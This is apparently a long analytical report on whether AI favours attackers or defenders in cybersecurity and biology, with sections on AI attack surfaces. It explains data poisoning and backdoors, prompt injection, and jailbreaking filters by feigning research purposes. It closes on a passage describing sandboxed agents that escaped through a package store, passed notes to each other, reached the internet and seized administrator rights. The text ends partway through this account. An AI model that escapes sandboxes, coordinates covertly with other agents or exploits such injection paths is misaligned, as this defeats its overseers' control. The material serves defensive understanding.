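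Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that exploited vulnerabilities rose from 10.5 to 18 a month and zero-days from eight to 11, with 22 in August. Google suggests that most of the growth came from N-days, possibly because AI helps attackers analyze patches and published demonstration code. A head start for defenders does not protect against N-day attacks, because they begin after the vendor has published a fix.

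*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that when the NCSC published its annual review on November 3, experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the rise in discoveries. The Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October. This account and Google's can both be right, because Google counted the different flaws attackers used, and that number can rise without a similar rise in break-ins.

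Horne still warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents within months, because old flaws are now much easier to find and exploit. The agency had already told organizations in *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'* to expect patches for decades of neglected problems. According to *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*, a summary of the review published by the technology trade association techUK, even state-linked intrusions often used flaws that the victims had not patched in time.

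### How long the head start lasts

One way to estimate the head start is to measure how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, since attackers can run open-weight models without supervision. Mosk reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, performed on cyber tasks like American models released four to seven months earlier. If the same lag holds for Mythos Preview, which launched on April 7, attackers would have an open-weight equal between August and November 2026. The launch partners had used the model for several weeks before the launch, which adds about a month to the head start.

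Later evidence suggests that the lower end is too short for exploit development. On ExploitBench, which tests how well models exploit flaws in the V8 engine, Mythos Preview scored 57 percent and Anthropic's public Opus 4.8 scored 38 percent. Woodward and Rogoyski report a score of 32 percent for Kimi K3 in late July, up from 24 percent for the best earlier open-weight model. An open-weight model would have needed another large improvement to match Mythos Preview in August.

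The lag may be shorter for finding flaws. *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up* tested eight models in Hacktron's harness on finding 15 flaws that developers had already fixed in a small web application. In a score weighted by severity, GPT-5.5 got 89 percent, the open-weight DeepSeek V4 got 69 and Opus 4.8 got 46. The researchers suspect that guardrails may have held Opus back. GPT-5.5 and a Google model found a critical flaw that let an outsider take over accounts, but no open-weight model did. A company that sells such searches ran the test on one small application, so the result is weak evidence about browsers or operating systems.

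Four to seven months is also too long an estimate for some attackers. GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview on some tests within about a month, so anyone who could get past its filters had to wait only that long. A government with its own models might not have to wait at all.

Each new restricted model gives defenders another head start, but it may also find more flaws that need patches. OpenAI's October search of Linux found hundreds of flaws while maintainers were still dealing with reports from earlier searches. If defenders can't install one round of patches before the next begins, their backlog can grow with each head start.

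### Small organizations and other countries

One objection is that restricted access helps the organizations that need it least. The launch partners were all American, and most were large companies with strong security teams. In April, IAPS noted that the named partners did not include major makers of industrial control equipment such as Siemens, Rockwell and Schneider Electric. Anthropic has not named the organizations it added in June, so some of these companies may now have access.

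Small organizations benefit from repairs to the software they share with everyone else, provided updates are automatic. A clinic doesn't need Mythos Preview to receive a safer browser, but these repairs don't fix its own booking software or a server that nobody maintains. The NCSC expects well-resourced organizations to gain most from defensive AI, according to techUK. The British government now pays 75 percent of the cost of a basic security certification for small businesses, which may help such a clinic more than access to a model it has no staff to use.

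Other countries' access to frontier models also depends on decisions made in Washington, as the withdrawal of Anthropic's two most advanced models in June showed. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments negotiate guaranteed access, keep open-weight models as a backup and share computing capacity with their neighbors. They consider it unrealistic for most countries to train their own frontier models. They add that basic security failures still cause most successful intrusions, so losing access is a growing danger more than an immediate one.

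Anthropic's exclusion of Chinese firms also affects people outside China who use Chinese routers and cameras. Criminals take over such devices in large numbers and use them to attack others. A policy that leaves these products with more flaws may therefore harm people in the countries it is meant to protect.

### Vetting and the limits of delay

Vetting can fail even when a developer chooses trustworthy organizations. The developer approves a company, but hundreds of its employees and contractors may then use the model, and an attacker needs only one of their accounts. North Korean operatives have gotten jobs at Western technology companies under false names. The risk grows with each organization that joins, so a program that reaches more small defenders is also harder to police.

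A developer that runs the model on its own servers can record what users do, limit how much they use it and close suspicious accounts. Stolen access is therefore less useful to an attacker than a stolen copy of the model. But defensive and offensive requests often look alike, so the developer may notice misuse only after the attacker has got what they wanted.

Even perfect vetting would not keep the capability scarce for long, because once one developer reaches it, others can reproduce it at a falling cost. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, accepts that a policy that depends on keeping it from others will eventually fail. She calls the time before it spreads an adaptation buffer and argues that governments and companies should use that time to prepare for attackers to have the capability too.

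In cybersecurity, preparing involves more than finding as many flaws as possible before the deadline. The NCSC's review argues that people cannot find and manually patch every flaw fast enough, and that developers should build software to prevent whole classes of flaws. Making that change will take much longer than seven months. IAPS suggests quicker steps, such as paying people to find and patch flaws in important open-source projects and setting up a program like Glasswing for makers of industrial equipment. Owners can also turn on automatic updates and replace devices that no longer receive them, which also reduces h for every later patch.

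## How the balance differs in biology

Software companies can send a fix to millions of computers overnight. Nobody can do that for the human body, so biology is a good test of which conclusions about software apply more widely. AI is dual-use in biology too. Luhachack, Connell and Berger write in *From capability uplift to capability governance* (2026) that AI tools can improve early warning of outbreaks and speed up vaccine discovery, but may also amplify misuse.

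### The claim that attackers have the advantage

In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) leave open whether AI helps attackers or defenders more in cybersecurity. In biosecurity, they consider offense currently favored. They rely on *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology*, a 2025 study by Casey Aveggio and colleagues at the research organization RAND. Stephen Turner's *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025), a blog post about the study, lists the five differences it identifies between attack and defense:

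- Pathogens multiply by themselves, while people have to discover, test, approve, manufacture and distribute vaccines and drugs.
- Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccines, stockpiles and response teams cost billions.
- Attackers can pick one of more than 1,500 known human pathogens, or a variant of one, while defenders have to prepare for all of them.
- Attackers can fail and try again, while a single failure of defense could be catastrophic.
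- Defenders have more money, better facilities and open access to science, while attackers have to work in secret.

Only the last of these favors defenders, but a count of four to one does not measure the size of the attackers' advantage. For a small group that cannot get a laboratory, the need for secrecy may outweigh everything else on the list. The cost comparison is also uneven, because it compares the cost of making one pathogen with that of protecting whole populations. Vaccines and stockpiles also protect people from natural outbreaks, so defenders benefit from the spending even if nobody attacks. The study is not mainly about AI, so it is weak evidence about which way AI is moving the balance.

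Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that successful biological attacks are exceedingly rare. Attackers could still have the advantage, because few people have both the expertise and the desire to attack, and the balance describes what happens when one of them does. But because attacks are so rare, researchers have almost no cases against which to check whether attackers have the advantage. The claim is plausible, but there is much less data to support it than there is for software, which has records of flaws, patches and attacks.

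### How fast defenses arrive and whether harm can be undone

Linux distributions can ship a security fix within a day. A vaccine takes much longer, partly because, as *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) puts it, safety constrains defense but not offense. A vaccine must not harm the healthy people who receive it, and doctors cannot take back a dose the way a software company can withdraw a faulty patch. The paper also warns against treating the fast development of COVID-19 vaccines as typical, since researchers have tried for 40 years to make one for HIV.

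Delay is harmful because pathogens multiply. Suppose an outbreak starts with 100 infections and the total doubles every week. After 14 weeks, about 1.6 million people have been infected. A defense that stopped the outbreak two weeks earlier would have limited the total to about 410,000. Real outbreaks slow down as people keep their distance or become immune, so this example only illustrates why a few weeks matter.

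Like a pathogen, a computer worm copies itself, but owners can disconnect an infected machine and restore it from a backup. Some digital harm is still permanent. A clinic can recover files that ransomware has locked, but it cannot take back letters that were stolen. In a pandemic, the worst harm is death, and nobody can recall a pathogen once it has spread worldwide.

The difference from biology is smaller for critical infrastructure. Unlike a browser that updates itself, some of these systems get patches late or never, and an attack on a water plant can injure people. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that attackers have the advantage in both biology and critical infrastructure.

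### The gap in DNA screening

No patch can remove people's vulnerability to most pathogens, although vaccines can protect them against some. But parts of biological defense are software, which developers can patch.

Companies use software to screen orders for custom-made DNA. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Bruce Wittmann and colleagues, calls DNA synthesis a key choke point because it turns digital designs into physical material. Their Microsoft-led team tested whether AI could get dangerous designs past the screening software. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that the software could not reliably detect AI-redesigned versions of proteins of concern. Heise's news report *Study* says the team tested more than 75,000 variants on four commercial systems,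 and Microsoft's summary says thousands went undetected.

The team handled the gap much as security researchers handle a zero-day. It developed patches with four DNA-synthesis companies, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, and the paper that described the gap also reported that the patches were in use. GlobalSpec reports that the updated tools caught 97 percent of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial. This doesn't show how much the patches improved detection, because the earlier figure of thousands covers all the variants, not just the most dangerous. The sequences were also computer predictions, so it is unclear how many of the missed ones would produce a working protein.

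Because the update left part of the gap open, publishing everything would still have been risky. Researchers who want the sensitive data have to apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit that vets requests. This compromise in the old dispute over full disclosure lets the public know that the weakness exists but limits the details to approved researchers.

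The repair was possible because the weakness was in a program that DNA suppliers could update centrally, which is much easier than persuading four hundred clinics to install a patch. However, the update helps only where suppliers use it. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre says that current tools screen for known proteins of concern, and that predicting dangerous new ones is still a significant challenge.

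### How cheaply an attacker can check the result

In software, attackers can test an exploit by running it. Bengio and colleagues write that AI-generated biological designs often fail, and that only real-world tests can identify the ones that work. Each test takes time and materials, and an attacker has to run it in secret. Defenders also depend on slow tests, including clinical trials, but they can run them openly and share the results. Attackers therefore lose most of the advantage that easy testing gives them in software.

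That could change as the designs improve. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* reports that in one kind of protein design, the biggest advance has been a higher share of designs that work. This means researchers need fewer tests for each success. AI agents can also operate some laboratory equipment, which may make the tests cheaper. Both developments also help people who design medicines.

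### Physical skill and the novice trial

In *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (RAND, 2026), Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, describes getting information from a model as one small step on a long path to an attack. Most of the other steps involve physical materials and laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with that work. The randomized trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 77 of them could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together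 simulate producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in.

The trial's main outcome was success in the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). A difference of one person is no evidence that AI made people worse, and the trial was too small to rule out a considerable benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without it. At the much lower rates they observed, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

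In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with anything from a moderate handicap to a large benefit. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one.

People with AI did tend to get further before they failed. A larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and they successfully grew cells about six days sooner. But the models often suggested the wrong materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the AI users came to think less of the models' help, while the people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

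These results show that a model can do well on a written test and still give little practical help. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3, one of the models available in the trial, outperformed 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. In software, an agent can carry out the work itself, so a beginner does not need to understand its advice or have any manual skill. That may partly explain why AI-assisted teams did so much better than human-only teams in the NeuroGrid hacking competition, although the teams were not randomly assigned.

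The trial could overstate or understate the present danger. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain their own materials, as a real attacker would. But the models they used are now more than a year old, and they had only four hours of training in using them. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the results as a worst-case estimate for frontier models.

Newer evidence is more about access to capable models and interest in misusing them than about success in a laboratory. Guerra's team recently found that several open-weight models were about as capable as frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was cheap and easy. According to War on the Rocks, Anthropic has disclosed five cases of people who hid their locations and asked Claude to help enhance a pathogen or toxin. The cases suggest that some people are trying, but not that Claude's help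 would have been enough to produce a weapon.

### Which conclusions about software carry over

It is as hard to judge purpose from a request in biology as in cybersecurity. Bengio and colleagues describe researchers who got past filters on dangerous biology by claiming to need the information for legitimate research, much as the spies in 2025 told Anthropic's model that they were testing security. Stricter filters would obstruct some honest users in biology too.

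Layers of defense are at least as valuable in biology. RAND (2026) recommends nine safeguards, from limits on access to dangerous information to rapid outbreak response, and argues that no single one is enough. In an invented example, an attacker has an independent 50 percent chance of completing each of five steps, so the chance of completing all five is about 3 percent. If AI makes one step certain, the chance rises to 6 percent, but if it raises every step to 80 percent, the chance is 33 percent. Knowing how much AI helps with one step therefore reveals little about the whole risk, which Guerra says is very hard to test. RAND also expects the best defense to depend on the attacker. Cutting off materials may stop a lone individual, while a state program may be easier to deter by raising the odds of getting caught.

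The prediction that defenders gain once both sides invest enough applies less easily to biology. Garfinkel and Dafoe derived it for software by assuming that defenders can find nearly all the flaws and make them harmless. Knowing about a pathogen does not provide a cure, and there are countless possible variants. Measures that work against many pathogens at once, such as cleaner indoor air and broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, are more like redesigning software so that a whole class of flaws cannot occur. They could eventually give defenders the advantage. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling such a shift "conceivable."

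A head start of only a few months is also less useful in biology. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone developed with a weaker model. Mozilla can fix hundreds of flaws in a few months, but RAND expects some of its nine safeguards to take years to build and test. Restricting access can still delay attackers in the meantime, but the case for it in biology depends on a longer delay than developers have achieved in cybersecurity.

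A longer delay also does more harm to honest researchers. Biologists share much of their data openly because they use it to make discoveries and save lives. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Guerra proposes tiers of access that would reserve the data most open to misuse for legitimate scientists and leave the rest public.

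## The attack surface of an AI system and how it is mapped

AI models can be targets of attacks as well as tools for them. To protect a system that contains a model, a company first has to find the places where an adversary could attack it.

### What counts as the attack surface

Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, proposed comparing versions of a program by counting the opportunities they give an attacker instead of counting their bugs. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, turned this idea into an exact definition, and a journal version followed in Manadhata and Wing's *An Attack Surface Metric* (2011). The definition assumes that an attacker has to send data into a system or receive data from it. The attack surface is everything an attacker can use to do so, written as three sets, ⟨M, C, I⟩:

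- M is the set of entry and exit points, the pieces of the program that take in data from outside or send data out.
- C is the set of channels, the connections through which outsiders reach the program, such as an open network port.
- I is the set of untrusted data items, meaning stored data that the program reads or writes and that outsiders can also reach, such as files, cookies and database records.

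In the clinic's appointment software, the code behind the letters page is both an entry and an exit point because it takes in a request and returns a letter. The web connection is a channel. If patients can upload documents that the program opens later, those documents are untrusted data items. When the login page passes a password to another part of the program, that part is an indirect entry point, although outsiders never contact it directly.

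Some of these items are much more useful to an attacker than others, so a simple count would be misleading. Manadhata and colleagues score each item by dividing the damage an attacker could do with it by the effort needed to access it, then add up the scores separately for M, C and I. A page that anyone can open and that runs with full control of the server scores higher than one that requires an administrator's password and has few privileges.

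The definition leaves out side channels, such as working out a secret from how long a computer takes to respond. Heumann, Keller and Tuerpe (2010) also consider it slightly tailored to computers that offer services over a network. Some parts of an AI system, such as the people who write training examples, fit it poorly. In AI security, "attack surface" therefore refers more broadly to all the points where an adversary can put something into a system, take something out or influence what it does.

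### Vulnerabilities, threats and threat models

The attack surface includes parts without vulnerabilities, or flaws, so the letters page would belong to it even if its code had no mistakes. According to Manadhata and colleagues, a large surface means that attackers can probably exploit a program's existing vulnerabilities with less effort and do more damage. They stress that it does not mean the program has many vulnerabilities.

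A threat is something harmful that could happen, such as a thief copying the clinic's letters. A threat model is a team's description of the attackers it has in mind, what they want and what they can do. For example, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can change a fixed number of a model's training examples and wants the model to seem normal most of the time. A thief with an employee's password is outside that threat model. Two clinics that run the same software in the same way have the same attack surface, but they can have different threat models if one worries about criminals and the other about a curious employee.

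### Training data

Data poisoning means adding or changing training examples so that a model learns something its developer did not intend. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains why this is hard to prevent. A large model may need trillions of tokens of text, so developers collect it from many websites, and usually no single organization controls all of it. Many datasets are lists of links to pages on other people's servers, and those pages can change after the list is published. Dataset publishers can supply a digital fingerprint of each page, which reveals later changes but not whether the page was malicious from the start.

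When an attacker poisons a model, the developer loses control over its behavior. A poisoned coding model might suggest insecure code, for instance. Poisoning can also create a backdoor, a harmful behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so ordinary tests can miss it.

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. Souly and colleagues tested whether the share matters by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

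For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. A share of 0.1 percent would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length. Collecting more data therefore does not dilute the poison as much as people had expected, and it gives attackers more places to plant it. Smaller experiments showed the same pattern for a backdoor that switched a model from English to German. The pattern also held for a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests, planted during fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples.

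This does not show that 250 web pages could compromise a current frontier model. The researchers placed the documents in the training data themselves, but an attacker would have to get them past the developer's selection and filters. They also did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. More complicated behavior, such as making an agent misuse its tools, may require more documents.

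### Weights and suppliers

An adversary who copies a model's weights (its parameters) can run it without the developer's filters, account checks or logs. For a restricted model, this would immediately end the defenders' head start. Stealing a model by querying it is much harder. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers have recovered one layer of commercial models this way, which is far from a working copy.

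An adversary who can change the weights can add a backdoor or remove the model's refusals. Customers can do some of this without breaking in, because some developers let them fine-tune models. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model.

Developers also rely on other companies for software libraries, plugins and sometimes whole models. A malicious supplier can influence everything its component touches, and the customer may not notice. People cannot check a model's weights for hidden behavior by reading them line by line, as they can with open-source code. Vassilev and colleagues cite attacks in which backdoors in a supplied model survived the customer's own fine-tuning or safety training. The attacker controlled the whole model in those cases, so these attacks are weak evidence of what someone who controls only a few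 web pages could do.

Honest suppliers can introduce vulnerabilities too. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face escaped their test environment through a zero-day vulnerability in third-party software.

### Servers and staff

The servers that run a model also handle customers' conversations, the developer's standing instructions and the filters that check requests. An intruder could read the conversations, alter the answers or switch off the filters. An ordinary software flaw or a stolen password could be enough, so the intruder might need no knowledge of AI. Vassilev and colleagues therefore advise looking at networks and storage along with the model. Users without special access can still try to overload the service, and so cut off other customers, by giving the model tasks that take a very long time.

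Staff can influence nearly every other part. An employee with access to the weights can copy them, and an administrator can change what the filters block. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate. They note that few researchers have studied how practical this would be. Infiltration in general is a real danger, since North Korean operatives have gotten technology jobs under false names.

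### How text becomes an instruction

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens. When a user asks an email assistant to summarize the morning's messages, the harness joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the text of the emails. The model predicts the next token from the whole sequence and repeats this until it has written a summary or a command for one of its tools. If one of the emails contains a sentence that reads like an order, the model may carry it out, which is called prompt injection.

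The harness tracks which words came from an email and can put markers around them, but the model processes the markers as more text. Training can make the model less likely to obey instructions inside the markers, but cannot rule this out. A parser, which divides input into parts by fixed rules, cannot reliably separate out the instructions beforehand either, because the same words can be legitimate or malicious. "Please forward this to the finance team" may be something the user wants the assistant to act on, or it may be an attacker's request.

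In many attacks the user is the victim. Vassilev and colleagues describe experiments with indirect prompt injection, in which text planted by a third party made systems give false summaries or leak private data. They warn that attackers could use the same method to promote fraudulent products. In a direct attack, the user writes the malicious text, often to get around the developer's restrictions (jailbreaking).

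Security specialists often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack on databases. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. On a badly written website, a visitor can type part of a command into a form, and the database will run it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterized queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

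The NCSC argued against the comparison in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C, its technical director for platforms research. A database handles commands and data differently, so programmers can enforce the separation, but a language model makes no such distinction and only predicts the next token. David C concludes that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely.

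Vassilev and colleagues, by contrast, call the flaw similar to the one behind SQL injection. They and David C agree that the cause is instructions and data arriving together, but he objects that the comparison leads developers to expect a fix as complete as the one for SQL injection. He prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy." A confused deputy is a program with special privileges that someone without those privileges tricks into acting on their behalf.

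Developers can make prompt injection harder, but that may not be enough. If a defense stops 99 percent of injected instructions, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, an attacker who sends 100 differently worded emails has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through. David C warns against filters that block known phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways. He advises limiting what the system can do if an injection succeeds, and not using a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

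Otherwise, he expects the history of SQL injection to repeat itself. Those attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them, and safer defaults became normal only after a decade of break-ins.

### Memory, tools and other agents

Some AI systems keep notes from earlier conversations or search a collection of documents before they answer. These stores are untrusted data items in Manadhata's sense if outsiders can get text into them. An instruction from an email that enters an assistant's memory on Monday could affect what the assistant does on Friday, after the user has deleted the email. Vassilev and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single malicious document in a collection steered a system's answers.

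Tools let a model act on an injected instruction. A chatbot that only writes text can mislead its user, but an agent that can send email or run code can do damage before anyone reads its answer. David C tells designers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to every tool. Tools also come with passwords and access keys, which an attacker could steal and use without the model. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, counts these credentials among the main targets, along with the tools, the agents' data and their decisions.

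Agents can also read messages from other agents. If one agent reads a malicious web page and includes the planted instruction in its report, the next agent may follow it, perhaps more readily because it came from another agent. Vassilev and colleagues describe how a malicious email could make an assistant send similar emails to all of its user's contacts. The contacts' assistants might do the same, so people the attacker never contacted could lose data.

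### Counting the paths through an email assistant

A hypothetical email assistant reads six kinds of source: emails from outsiders, emails from colleagues, attachments, calendar invitations, chat messages and web pages. Three of its eight tools fetch private information by searching the mailbox, opening stored files or looking up contacts. Two can send information out, by sending email or opening web pages. The other three set reminders, sort messages and delete messages.

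Text from any source could trigger any tool, so m kinds of source and k tools create m × k direct paths from untrusted text to an action. Here that is 6 × 8 = 48 paths. Removing one tool usually eliminates six of them, and blocking one kind of source eliminates eight.

If the assistant can use two tools in a row, there are 6 × 8 × 8 = 384 sequences. Most are useless to an attacker, but stealing data requires only one that fetches something private and then sends it out. The table shows how the numbers of direct paths and theft sequences change when the owner removes a permission.

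| Permission removed | Direct paths | Theft sequences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 × 8 = 48 | 6 × 3 × 2 = 36 |
| Setting reminders | 6 × 7 = 42 | 6 × 3 × 2 = 36 |
| Sending email | 6 × 7 = 42 | 6 × 3 × 1 = 18 |
| Opening web pages | 5 × 7 = 35 | 5 × 3 × 1 = 15 |
| Sending email and opening web pages | 5 × 6 = 30 | 5 × 3 × 0 = 0 |

Removing either reminders or email leaves 42 direct paths, but only removing email makes theft harder, which is why Manadhata and colleagues weight each item by the damage it allows. Opening web pages matters more than it seems to. It brings in untrusted text, so removing it also removes a source. It can also leak information, because the web address the assistant requests can contain what it has just read.

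Removing only the email permission would still leave 18 ways to get data out of the mailbox, though the owner might think there were none. Even with no theft sequences left, an attacker could still get the assistant to delete messages.

### The published maps

A team that builds such an assistant can start its list of possible attacks from the NIST taxonomy, whose latest edition dates from March 2025. Six people at NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco and the American and British governments' AI institutes wrote it, drawing on published research, conversations with experts and their own work. The taxonomy sorts attacks on generative AI by the attacker's goal (disrupting a service, corrupting its output, exposing private information or enabling misuse) and by what the attacker controls (training data, the model, the material it reads or only the questions it receives).

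A team can therefore start from what an outsider controls and look up the attacks this allows, along with defenses and their known weaknesses. For the email assistant, a stranger controls some of what the model reads, so the team would look up indirect prompt injection. The section on agents is short because, as Vassilev and colleagues write, research on agent security was still at an early stage.

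MITRE, an American nonprofit research organization, maintains ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems. It lists tactics, which are the attacker's intermediate goals, and techniques for achieving them. The evidence comes from research, real incidents and cases that users submit. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) describes a rating for how much evidence supports each technique. A team can use these ratings to prioritize techniques with stronger evidence over those rated "feasible", which have worked only in a research setting.

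ATLAS has grown quickly. In September 2025 it had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. A later count by EC-Council, a security training company, gives 170 techniques and 57 case studies. If the 170 include sub-techniques, the comparable earlier number is 112. *Secure AI v2 Release* (Cunningham, 2026) credits collaboration with industry for part of the growth. Zenity, for example, helped write the techniques for attacking agents. Such companies see many attacks, but they also benefit when a catalog draws attention to the risks their products address.

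The catalog is most useful for working out the order of an attack. MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without constant human oversight, and looked for techniques the attackers depended on. If several attacks on the email assistant need the same step, blocking it may stop them all.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community of security specialists, publishes two shorter lists. On August 3, it released the current Top 10 for applications built on language models (OWASP, 2026). Hundreds of experts contributed, and OWASP says the research drew on thousands of real incidents. The list for agents came out in December 2025 and, according to OWASP (2025), took more than a year and had over 100 contributors.

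SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection is still first on OWASP's language-model list, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. Excessive agency, which includes giving a system more permissions than it needs, rose from sixth place. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* explains that the ranking is still based mainly on a community vote. OWASP also analyzed incidents for the first time in this edition, and the vote and the incident data fully matched on only one entry, sensitive information disclosure. The ranking therefore reflects specialists' concerns more than how often each problem occurs.

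The table matches the parts of an AI system to the closest entries in the NIST taxonomy and the OWASP lists. The entries for agents come from FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. The matches are approximate because the lists divide the subject differently.

| Part of the system | NIST (Vassilev and colleagues) | OWASP, language models (SC Media) | OWASP, agents (FINOS) |
|---|---|---|---|
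| Training data | Data poisoning | Data and model poisoning | No close match |
| Weights | Model poisoning, model extraction | Data and model poisoning | No close match |
| Suppliers | Supply chain attacks | Supply chain risks | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
| Servers | Increased computation | Unbounded consumption | No close match |
| Text the model reads | Indirect prompt injection | Prompt injection | Agent goal hijack |
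| Memory and document stores | Knowledge base poisoning | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Memory and context poisoning |
| Tools and permissions | Compromising connected resources | Excessive agency | Unexpected code execution |
| Other agents | Self-propagating injections | No close match | Insecure inter-agent communication |
| Staff | No close match | No close match | Human-agent trust exploitation |

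Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* says that security teams use the language-model list as a checklist when they write threat models or plan red teaming (attacking their own system to find its weaknesses). A checklist is quick to use but easy to treat as a formality. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) gives this as a reason to use a shared vocabulary like that of ATLAS. In the consultancy's experience, teams without one often overlook risks or merely tick boxes.

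The builders of the email assistant could use the OWASP lists to check for parts they forgot, the NIST taxonomy to see what a stranger could do by sending an email, and ATLAS to trace how an attack might continue from there. They would still have to count the 48 paths themselves, because the paths depend on which sources and tools they connected.

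## Why maps of the attack surface miss things

A team that works carefully through the published taxonomies can still leave out the path an attacker takes. Five things commonly go wrong.

### Five reasons

A map lists only the parts its makers thought of. For example, the count of 48 paths through the email assistant included contact lookup only as a tool. But a contact's entry may contain a name or note that the contact wrote, so the address book is also a source of outside text, and counting it as one adds eight paths.

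Natural language allows too many possible inputs to list. A programmer can test every answer to a form that asks for a date, but an assistant that reads email accepts any text. Even with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 10^60 possible 20-word messages. A map of the attack surface can show that strangers' emails reach the model, but not which emails will change the model's behavior.

Parts that are harmless alone can together allow an attack. Suppose the clinic's software emails a login code to patients who forget their passwords, and the front desk changes patients' email addresses over the phone. A caller could have a patient's address changed to their own, request a code, and read the patient's letters. A team that reviews each part separately doesn't check such combinations, and a system with 50 parts has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three.

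The running system also drifts from the documented one. A technician might open remote access to the clinic's server to fix a fault and forget to close it, while the network diagram still shows no remote access. OpenAI writes that such gaps often come from human error, or from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks.

Finally, a boundary that held against a weaker model can fail against a stronger one, even if the system hasn't changed. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Opus 4.6 almost always failed against a target that Mythos Preview usually broke. More generally, defenses that developers tested only against fixed attacks have often failed against adaptive ones.

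### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test whether two models could turn a given vulnerability into a working exploit. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Each agent worked in its own sandbox. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests so that it could measure the models' full ability.

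OpenAI's *Incident Technical Report* explains that the agents had no direct internet connection. They could install software from Artifactory, a package store made by the company JFrog, which OpenAI ran on its own servers. OpenAI therefore thought the agents were isolated from the internet and from one another. Both beliefs depended on the store doing nothing except supplying packages, and agents had been using it for other things for weeks:

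- On May 8, an agent in a training run got a task that it could not complete without the internet. It tried to get out through the store and failed.
- On May 12, another agent left a note in the store asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own.
- On May 26, agents reached the internet through the store. Around that time, an internal team saw both the messages and the forbidden internet access.
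- On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the store. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test.
- On July 4, the agents' activity overloaded the store and it went down. Responders then discovered the takeover, rebuilt the store, blocked the known route to administrator rights and reported the flaw to JFrog.
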